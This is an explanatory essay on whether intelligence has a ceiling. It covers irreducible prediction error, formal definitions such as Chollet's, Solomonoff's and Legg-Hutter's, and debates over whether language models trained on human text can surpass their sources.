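# Returns to pattern recognition and the ceiling on intelligence

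## What does it mean for intelligence to have a ceiling?

Intelligence has a ceiling on a task if there is a level of performance that no system can exceed. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether such levels exist, whether the best humans are already close to them, and how much a machine would gain by going further. Most of the dispute is about pattern recognition, which means learning regularities from data and using them to judge new cases without working through every possibility. Some writers hold that getting better at this stops bringing benefits somewhere near the level of the most capable people, while others think there is much room for improvement above that level.

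In July 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith gave an example of a possible ceiling on intelligence on his blog Noahpinion, repeating a suggestion he had first made a year earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but sounds like any fairly smart person when asked where to have lunch. Smith expects AI to become better than Tao at mathematics, but suspects that it may never become much better than a thoughtful human at choosing a place for lunch, because much better may not be possible. Whoever recommends a restaurant knows only a few things about the diner and the restaurants, and thinking harder does not supply the other facts that affect the meal, such as how the cook's morning has gone.

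The contrast is only an impression, since nobody has measured how good Tao's lunch advice is. It could also be explained by experience, because Tao has spent his working life on mathematics and presumably very little of it on restaurants. Still, the example shows why a ceiling needs a named task, a measure and a set of available data. A friend who has eaten with the diner for twenty years has more data than the cleverest stranger, so the friend has a higher ceiling and can give better advice.

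A ceiling is also different from diminishing returns, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Returns diminish when each equal gain in a system's ability improves its results by less than the one before. For example, if a score rises by one point every time ability doubles, each further point requires twice as large a gain in ability as the last, but the score has no upper limit.

### Pattern recognition, simulation and search

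To understand what reaching the limit of pattern recognition would mean, it helps to distinguish it from the other parts of skilled thinking. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides human expertise roughly into two parts. Experts acquire accurate mental representations of how things in their field usually look and behave, and they use these representations to run mental simulations. Sotala treats acquiring the representations as equivalent to pattern recognition.

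His main illustration comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A firefighter lieutenant took his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire, but the water they sprayed on it did very little. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor where they had been standing then collapsed into a basement, where the real fire was burning. He had not suspected that the house had a basement, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he listed what had bothered him: the fire had not reacted to water as it should, the room was much too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the house was quiet, though a fire that hot should have been loud. He had compared the scene with the fires he knew and found that it did not match, without being aware of the reasons.

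Mental simulation is slower and more deliberate than pattern recognition. A firefighter who has to lift someone out of an awkward spot may imagine attaching the rescue harness at one point on the body, then at another, and consider where the load would fall each time. Simulation also depends on pattern recognition, since the firefighter needs experience to know which attachments are worth imagining. But it is a separate ability with its own limits. Klein found that human simulations tend to stop at around three causal factors and six changes of state, and he guessed that working memory was the reason.

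Search means working through possible moves, proofs or plans one after another, rather than judging at a glance. Blind search soon becomes hopeless. If a problem offers 30 options at every step and takes ten steps to solve, there are about 590 trillion sequences to try. If learned judgement can narrow the 30 options to the three most promising each time, 59,049 sequences remain, which a computer can try quickly. Sotala makes the same point about the theorem-proving programs of his day, which could tell which steps in a proof were valid but not which were worth taking.

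A limit on pattern recognition would not necessarily be a limit on intelligence as a whole. Someone who recognised patterns as well as possible might still do better by simulating more factors at once or searching further. An argument for a ceiling on intelligence would therefore also have to cover limits on simulation and search.

### Three separate claims

People who say that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level usually make three claims without distinguishing them. The first is that, for a given task and given data, there is a best possible predictor. The second is that the best humans are already close to it. The third is that any remaining gains beyond the best humans are worth little. The argument that future AI will offer only modest gains because prediction has limits depends on all three claims, but people often present evidence for one as if it established the others.

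A case with exact numbers makes it easier to see how they come apart.

### The chance of rain

Suppose a forecaster has to state the chance of rain every morning. It rains on seven days out of ten, and nothing in the available data distinguishes the wet days from the dry ones, so the chance of rain given the data is 70% each day.

Log loss is a score for forecasts of this kind. On each day, take the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, take its logarithm to base 2, and drop the minus sign. The result is in bits, and lower is better. A forecaster who said 50% scores one bit whatever the weather does. One who said 100% scores zero if it rains and infinity if it does not. For a forecaster who always states the same probability q, the average comes to

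−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q).

The table gives this average for five forecasters.

| Stated chance of rain | Score on a wet day | Score on a dry day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.737 | 1.322 | 0.912 |
| 70% | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.881 |
| 80% | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.922 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 3.322 | 1.103 |

The forecaster who says 70% has the lowest average. Going from 70% to 80% subtracts 0.193 bits on each wet day but adds 0.585 bits on each dry one, and wet days, though more common, are not common enough to make up for the difference. A forecaster who says 90% does even worse than one who says 50%.

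No forecaster using these data can average below 0.881 bits in the long run, whatever its method, though a lucky one might for a week. That figure is the irreducible error, the error that remains for the best possible predictor given the data it has. Here, that predictor forecasts a 70% chance of rain, which is the true probability, but it can't tell whether it will rain on a particular day.

The forecasters now get a new instrument that reads high on half of all mornings and low on the other half. The chance of rain is 90% on high days and 50% on low days, so it still rains on 70% of days overall. A forecaster who uses the readings properly averages 0.469 bits on high days and 1 bit on low days, or 0.734 bits overall. The instrument lowers the floor by 0.147 bits, even though it leaves the forecaster less sure than before on half of the mornings.

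That drop is larger than 0.119 bits, the entire difference between a forecaster who always says 50% and the best possible predictor without the instrument. In this example, one new source of data improves predictions more than any amount of skill with the old sources could. Irreducible error therefore depends on the data available, and a claim that rain "cannot be predicted better than this" is incomplete unless it specifies which data the predictor has.

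In the 2016 preprint of his paper, Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork and intuition until modern meteorological theory made it far more reliable. He concludes that a field's predictability depends on the abilities and technology of whoever is predicting. This accurately describes what people experience, but it covers two different changes. A new instrument lowers the floor on forecasting error, while a better theory applied to the same readings brings the forecaster closer to the existing floor.

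From the outside, a real limit can be very hard to tell apart from an apparent one. Suppose the instrument had always hung on the wall, but nobody had noticed its connection with rain. The best forecasters would have settled at 0.881 bits year after year, and might well have concluded that they had reached the limit, even though the true floor with the data they already had was 0.734 bits. A long plateau among experts is some evidence that they are near the limit, but they could all be missing the same pattern.

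Poor feedback can produce a plateau too. Sotala cites a review by James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions that perform well, and clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those that perform badly. Forecasters face the same task daily and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new sort of problem each time and may never find out. In such fields, experience may not improve judgement even when there is plenty left to learn.

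### How the claims come apart

Even if a best possible predictor exists, people may be far from it and have a great deal to gain by moving closer. Before modern meteorology, there was some best weather forecast that the barometers and ships' logs of the time could have supported, and people's actual guesses were far from it. Sotala makes the general point that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are close to them.

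People can also be near the limit while the small remaining gap matters a lot. The forecaster who says 60% when the true chance of rain is 70% is only 0.031 bits above the floor. Suppose someone offers contracts that pay a dollar if it rains, at 65 cents each. This forecaster thinks the price is too high, sells, and loses five cents a contract on average, while a rival who says 70% buys and gains five cents. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the same 0.031 bits make no difference, because any sensible person would take one at either probability. Log loss does not measure the value of a better prediction, which depends on the decision it is used for.

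The nearness claim partly depends on the existence claim, since nobody can be close to a limit that doesn't exist. But the limit need not be a predictor that anyone could build. A series of ever larger machines might approach 0.881 bits without any of them reaching it. There would then be no best machine, but a good human forecaster could still be very close to the limit.

Finally, gains in intelligence can be worth little even when nobody is near a ceiling. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a parable about aircraft from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. Before Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for many years, and some people supposed that commercial space travel would come soon. Airliners today cruise at about the speed of the 747. Physics allows much faster flight, but for most passengers the extra speed was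 not worth its price. The value of intelligence may level off in a similar way if other things run short first. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion piece in News India Times from September 2026, gives the Manhattan Project as an example. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The physicists' share of the cost doesn't measure their contribution, since there would have been no bomb without them, but cleverer physicists would still have had to wait for the plants.

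### The main positions

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound that smart humans have not quite reached. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that people are already close to the irreducible error in tasks such as forecasting political events. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that uncertainty grows so quickly further into the future that it limits how intelligent anything can be. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but produces no new facts, so contact with reality sets the limit. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but expects that AI could still improve substantially on humans. Smith argued in July that AI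 could add enormously to what people produce even if individual human thinking is near its ceiling. By September, when he introduced Ramez Naam's guest post *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), expects AI to do approximately everything better than people within the lifetimes of people alive today.

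## Does any definition of intelligence contain a maximum?

The forecasters in the rain example had a ceiling because they had one task and one score. Whether intelligence in general has a ceiling depends on the definition, and people don't agree on one. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions. Many stress skill at particular tasks, while others stress the ability to learn new ones, and the choice between them affects where a ceiling would lie.

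### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

For Chollet, skill is not intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that a developer can buy any amount of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and meet every new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough entries it would play superbly and still be helpless at any other game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, his formula is roughly

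skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is high if the simplest program that does perfectly in training needs a lot of rewriting to do well on the test. To score a system, Chollet averages over a range of tasks, with more weight on those that people value more.

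The optimum appears in the denominator, where Chollet counts as experience whatever an optimally intelligent learner could have learned from the data at each step. A learner that misses some of it needs more examples, and these count too. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow one takes a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one. A learner that wastes no information can't improve any further on that task, because it can't extract more than the data contain.

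Chollet later compared this optimum to a perfect sphere. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, an April 2026 post by the blogger Alex Towell, quotes him as saying that improving intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a tower that can always grow taller, which is how people wrongly picture it. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work makes little difference.

The definition implies that intelligence has a maximum, but it leaves open how close people already are to it. In 2019 Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and thought that machines might exceed it. Towell understands him to have come to believe, by the time of the later post, that people are already near the optimum.

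Some of the evidence for this concerns how little data people need. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how companies train AI, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), which is at least 50,000 times as much text. But this only compares people with today's models, and both could be far from the best possible learner. The figure for people also leaves out everything they see and touch, and the knowledge that evolution built into the brain, which Chollet's formula would count among the priors.

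Towell accepts that people are close to optimal at learning from few examples, but objects that this doesn't make them close to optimal in general. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. If a pattern depends on 500 variables together, a person can write them all in a notebook but still has to relate them a few at a time. His main example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence one another's positions. Scientists with supercomputers worked for decades on predicting the folded shapes before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded.

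Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of known proteins, so by his definition it has great skill but not necessarily much intelligence. This would preserve the ceiling but make it matter less, because a limit on how efficiently a system learns does not limit what it can do. A machine that learns no more efficiently than a person could still become far more skilled by taking in ten thousand times as much experience, wherever that much is available.

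Chollet's own paper also contains evidence that people are efficient only at some things. Given a few points on a map, people quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always picking the farthest point. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and almost helpless in four. Chollet connects this with the machinery the brain evolved for navigating in two dimensions. How close people are to the optimum therefore depends on which tasks go into the average.

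### The no free lunch theorem

In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level, Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the no free lunch theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. If all possible problems mattered equally, a system could get better at some only by getting worse at others, and no system could be the most intelligent overall.

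Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to worlds with and without patterns. Across all possible sequences of coin flips, a thousand heads in a row are followed by a tail exactly as often as by another head, but in the actual world nobody should bet on that basis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it concerns only random instances of a problem, on which nothing can outperform brute-force search.

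Yudkowsky then ranked several predictors by how wide a range of patterns they can learn. One that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule, a formula from the eighteenth century, is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails this comes to about two-thirds, and given enough flips the rule can learn any fixed bias, but it can't learn the order of the flips. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, Laplace's rule settles on one-third for heads and keeps losing about 0.918 bits per flip, while a person soon notices the repetition and loses almost nothing.

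### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, above people in this ranking. A Solomonoff inductor considers every computer program that could have generated the data and gives each a starting weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then combines the programs' predictions, giving less weight to programs that have predicted badly.

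The total error of this method has an upper bound. Suppose the shortest program describing the true process, including its probabilities, is K bits long. The inductor initially gives that program a weight of 2^(−K), so it assigns any whole sequence of observations at least 2^(−K) times the true probability. Taking logarithms shows that its total log loss is at most K bits more than that of a predictor who knew the true process from the beginning, however long the sequence is.

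If the weather followed a rule that took 1,000 bits to write down, the inductor would average at most 0.1 bits a day above the irreducible error over 10,000 days, and at most 0.001 bits over a million days. If the process involves no chance, every wrong guess adds at least one bit to the inductor's total error, so it makes at most K wrong guesses in all. K depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits.

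No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because it would have to work out what every possible program does, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever produce its next output. A computer can approximate the method by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is. Towell identifies Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum behind Chollet's ball. If that is right, nobody can compare a person with a perfect learner by giving both the same puzzles.

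### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter extended this approach from prediction to action. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent whose intelligence is being measured, and μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards in all such environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

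A toy version with two worlds shows how a maximum arises. In each, the agent presses a left or right button ten times. The first world takes 2 bits to describe, which gives it a weight of 1/4, and it rewards left presses. The second takes 3 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/8, and it rewards right presses. An agent that knew which world it was in would score 0.375. An agent that doesn't know does best by pressing left first, because the left-rewarding world has more weight, and switching to right if no reward comes. It misses one of the ten rewards in the second world, so it scores 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.3625, the maximum for any agent that isn't told which world it is in.

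Hutter designed AIXI, an idealised agent, to maximise expected reward across all computable worlds under these same weights, so it has the highest score by construction. Like Solomonoff induction, it has the defect that no computer can run it, and real agents can approach its score but never reach it.

The choice of programming language matters more for the Legg-Hutter measure than for prediction, where its effect fades as data accumulate. Description lengths set the measure's weights permanently. If another language swapped the description lengths of the two toy worlds, pressing right first would become the more intelligent policy. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligences and thinks a useful measure has to take human tasks as its reference.

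In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter imagines a world of only tic-tac-toe games. Intelligence there has a low ceiling, because several strategies never lose and nothing can behave more intelligently than a player who follows one. Machines can learn these strategies by playing against themselves, and computers a million times faster would play no better. A world of chess would also have a ceiling, because perfect play exists. But searching every game to its end is far beyond any practical computer, so players could keep improving without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit.

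He also shows that whether intelligence appears to have a ceiling can depend heavily on the choice of scale. Replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps all players in the same order but removes the maximum. A score of 0.99 becomes 100, and 0.999 becomes 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, since a player who gains 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent. But he adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power. Yudkowsky makes a related point by analogy, noting that a supernova is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone who relied on a fireproof suit.

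Hutter doesn't know where people fall on the Legg-Hutter scale, but he doubts that they are near the top. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, people are more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series should stop there. He doesn't rule out that people are near the top, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often made sense after someone worked out what goal it served. People may therefore be better at achieving their goals than they appear.

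Some researchers instead define "superintelligence" as a maximum. Hector Zenil of King's College London, in an interview in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), uses the word for a system that is flawless at finding the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. Even this system could not foresee random events. By this definition, a machine that outdid every human at every intellectual task would still not be superintelligent if it occasionally missed a pattern.

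### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that there is a meaningful scale on which to look for a maximum. He gave his reasons in a 2022 debate on Aaronson's blog, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker accepts that IQ tests are useful for studying differences among people. Those who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at remembering digits, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a general factor called g. But g describes variation within the human range, much as a consumer magazine's overall rating describes variation among cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but nobody could learn how to build a supercar by extrapolating the rating. Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall digits far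 better than any human.

The writer Sarah Constantin, whose argument Aaronson summarises, argued against Pinker from his own defence of IQ. The general factor accounts for much of the variation across nearly every intelligence test, and it correlates with physical features such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. It might therefore measure something that would still make sense well above the highest human level. This is possible, but correlations among human abilities needn't hold in systems with a different design. The digit-recalling programs of the 1970s excelled at one part of the test without gaining much general ability. That is a good reason not to extrapolate test scores, but it doesn't rule out a broader ability that could increase.

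Pinker also called superintelligence incoherent and compared it to Superman's powers. Anyone can list those powers and would recognise a man who had them, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength. Real machines fly and see X-rays by different means. Aaronson replied that he calls an idea coherent if people could recognise an example of it. By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though presumably impossible, and a square circle is incoherent.

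Aaronson's example of superintelligence is a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. If Pinker agrees that people could recognise such a mind, he and Aaronson disagree about whether one could exist. Aaronson sees no reason in physics or logic why such a mind could not exist, and doubts that evolution brought the human brain near the physical limits.

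Aaronson answered the complaint that superintelligence lumps together unrelated abilities by saying that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about the computer. Playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations seem to have little in common, yet one kind of machine now does them all. The way companies train AI still gives some support to Pinker's doubts about a common ability. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes companies hiring management consultants, lawyers and even specialists in formatting Word documents to produce training examples for one skill after another. A single model learns all these skills, but part of its breadth comes from many separate efforts.

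The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject a single scale for a different reason. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments, but they think any way of weighting all the possible goals and environments is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about equally plausible. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They expect this unevenness to last, and think it much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything.

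Systems can sometimes be compared without a single scale, however. If one system does better than another at every task, it ranks higher no matter how the tasks are weighted. Superintelligence in the usual sense, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, requires little more than this kind of comparison. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence is not a simple scale and that AI may run into bottlenecks, but denies that the bottlenecks must lie near the human level. It points out that people far surpass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either.

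Doubts about the scale also affect the case for a ceiling. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus, December 2026), Mike Brock criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for writing about "linearly increasing intelligence". Brock objected that the phrase only makes sense if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. Anyone who says that returns to intelligence diminish makes the same assumption. If Pinker or Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, it makes no more sense to say that people are near the top of the scale than to say that machines will climb far above them.

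Individual tasks still have their own ceilings, and a definition is sometimes enough to prove that one exists, but not to show how far people are from it. Perfect play is defined the same way in tic-tac-toe and chess. An adult who never loses at tic-tac-toe has already reached the maximum, while measuring how far chess players are from perfect play takes evidence from actual games.

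## What could a perfect predictor of human writing do?

Companies first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to lower its log loss. Learning to predict people's writing doesn't necessarily prevent the model from becoming more capable than the writers.

### A mind in a box

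In 2023 Yudkowsky argued against this conclusion with a thought experiment. He imagined a mind shut in a box, whose only job is to predict the next word of every text on the internet, giving as much probability as possible to the word that actually follows. He asked whether this job requires no more than human intelligence, or no more than the intelligence of the smartest person who ever wrote anything online.

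One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer can pick two primes and multiply them in a minute with pencil and paper. The mind in the box sees 8,633 first and has to work out which primes produced it. If it knows only that a two-digit prime comes next, it has 21 candidates, and spreading its probability evenly over them gives a log loss of about 4.4 bits. A mind that can factor the number has zero log loss. With longer primes, multiplication stays easy while factoring gets much harder, and Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage the factoring for primes of any significant size. But the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

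Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry. A scientist writing up an experiment only has to report the results, while a predictor has to anticipate them. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors writing case notes on a new disease they don't understand record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A crude predictor might guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving on such guesses across many patients, a predictor would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

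Mistakes and inventions are also easier to produce than to predict. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up four nonsense words, ending with "mongo", which takes no skill. A predictor that had heard the first three words, and perhaps read the speaker's whole social media history, would have to understand that person extraordinarily well to give "mongo" a 20% chance. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human.

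The commenter who replied in most detail agreed that prediction does not stop at the human level, but rejected this comparison with people. The commenter argued that human brains also try to predict what their senses will deliver next, and that doing so perfectly would require understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. One example was a friend who analysed particle collisions for the paper that reported the Higgs boson, and whose brain therefore had to model what enormous numbers of collisions would produce. Scott Alexander draws the same parallel in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which describes the theory that brains learn by constantly predicting the next piece of sensory data.

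If an open-ended task were enough to produce unlimited ability, people would already have it. The commenter noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that this doesn't show how clever they are. Real predictors have limited data and computing power, and a sensible one would use very little of either to guess nonsense words. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the argument that a system trained on human text can't become smarter than its sources, and the two agreed that this argument is wrong. How capable a real system becomes depends on its design and resources, which the thought experiment doesn't specify.

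### Sutskever's two versions

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used a more familiar kind of text, the detective novel. Alan Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) records Sutskever's conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to announce who the culprit is, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the culprit's name.

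If there are eight equally likely suspects, a reader who has understood nothing has a loss of 3 bits on the culprit's name, and one who has solved the case has a loss close to zero. The author presumably chose the culprit before planting the clues, so writing the name was easier than predicting it. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports Sutskever's explanation that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

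The example also has limits. An experienced reader may score well by suspecting whoever seems least likely, without following the clues. If the clues fit two suspects equally well, even a perfect predictor gives each a 50% chance and scores one bit. In a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever acknowledged this kind of limit, saying that a model can't see the future but can narrow down the possibilities. Solving the mystery also barely affects the model's overall score. In an 80,000-word novel, saving 3 bits on the last word lowers the average by less than 0.0001 bits per word.

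Sutskever gave his second version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked whether predicting human text could do more than match human performance. Sutskever suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. To predict ordinary people well, the model must have learned how their thoughts and characteristics lead to what they do. It could then combine those thoughts and characteristics into a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive.

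One difficulty is that a perfect predictor of people reproduces their mistakes. Suppose 30% of the pupils on a homework forum add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5, while the rest correctly get 5/6. The best possible predictor gives 2/5 a probability of 30%. Predicting answers to every sum this well would require knowing both the right answers and the ways pupils go wrong, which is more than most of the pupils know. But if a student had the predictor answer this sum by sampling from its probabilities, the answer would be 2/5 in 30% of cases. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors but is less error-prone herself.

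Asking a perfect predictor for a wise person's answer doesn't necessarily help. On the internet, a passage that begins "The greatest mathematician who ever lived then explained the proof" is probably by a novelist. A perfect predictor would continue it as the novelist did, perhaps with a brilliant-sounding paragraph that doesn't prove anything, because a real proof would be a less accurate prediction. Sutskever's idea therefore needs a model that can extrapolate from the people described in its training text to someone who isn't, and accuracy on existing text doesn't guarantee that ability. He claimed only that this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

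Developers have other ways to draw out a model's knowledge. Sutskever told Huang that after a model learns to predict text, it goes through a second stage of training that shapes its behavior without adding knowledge. If he is right, a model can contain considerably more knowledge after the first stage than its output shows.

### How predictable is text?

Even a perfect predictor would have an average log loss above zero, because nobody can fully foresee what a writer will put next. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) states that an ideal predictor's average log loss equals the entropy of the next token, given the preceding text. This entropy is the irreducible error for text, and it depends on how much of that preceding text the predictor has read.

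Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a passage. He took his results to suggest that context beyond about 100 characters hardly helped. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models and much longer passages. At 100 characters the models' scores were within Shannon's bounds, but they kept improving out to about 10,000 characters. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off on general web text, though it apparently did on poetry. With more context, the models could predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty.

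Nobody knows where the floor for English lies. These scores show only that it is no higher than the models' losses. Scheibner and colleagues consider one explanation in which each text has a hidden theme that a reader gradually works out. If so, the uncertainty left once the reader knows the theme must be less than half a bit per character, or half the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their results are also consistent with an older conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero as the text gets longer, though much more slowly than Shannon's data suggested.

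The scaling laws of the early 2020s, equations that developers fitted to the losses of many language models, included an estimate of it. A common form was

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E. Researchers often interpreted E as the entropy of text, but it was an extrapolation from models of limited size, and it depended on which texts they predicted and how far back they could read. A model that sees only the last 2,000 tokens can't use a clue from 5,000 tokens earlier, so a value of E fitted to such models may be higher than the floor for a reader of the whole book.

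### People against language models

People are far from the best possible at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people work through random passages of web text. At each step a player guessed the next token and then saw the right one. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% correct. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, did better than every player. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

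Part of the gap may arise because models divide text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and the players had little experience with them. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The human log loss estimated from their answers was worse than that of GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters. This comparison is less certain, because the players could choose only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

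So people are not near the ceiling on this task, at least after only a few hours' practice. But the models that beat them were worse at writing coherent text. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including rare names and odd facts that no single person would know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may owe some of their advantage to knowledge of such names and facts, and could still be poor at planning. People also have little reason to practise guessing tokens, so their poor scores are weak evidence that they could improve as much at work they have trained for.

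### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it learned from, even without understanding them deeply, if their mistakes differ enough to partly cancel. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three judges is right about 65% of the time, a vote of eleven about 75%, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

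A language model trained on all the judges' answers would learn to give the right answer a probability of 60%. If it drew its answers from those probabilities, it would be no better than a single judge. Developers can change this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the right answer from 60% to 69%. Close to zero, it nearly always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote.

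In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chess by training small language models on text records of games from the website Lichess. The records included no board positions, explanation of the rules or player ratings. The three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at several levels of strength.

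At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third, which had learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistakes players make. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who blunders at random, so a vote removes many of the blunders. But 1500 players tend to miss the same things, so they are not like 2000 players who blunder at random. Consistent with this explanation, the stronger players' moves were less varied in positions that came up often.

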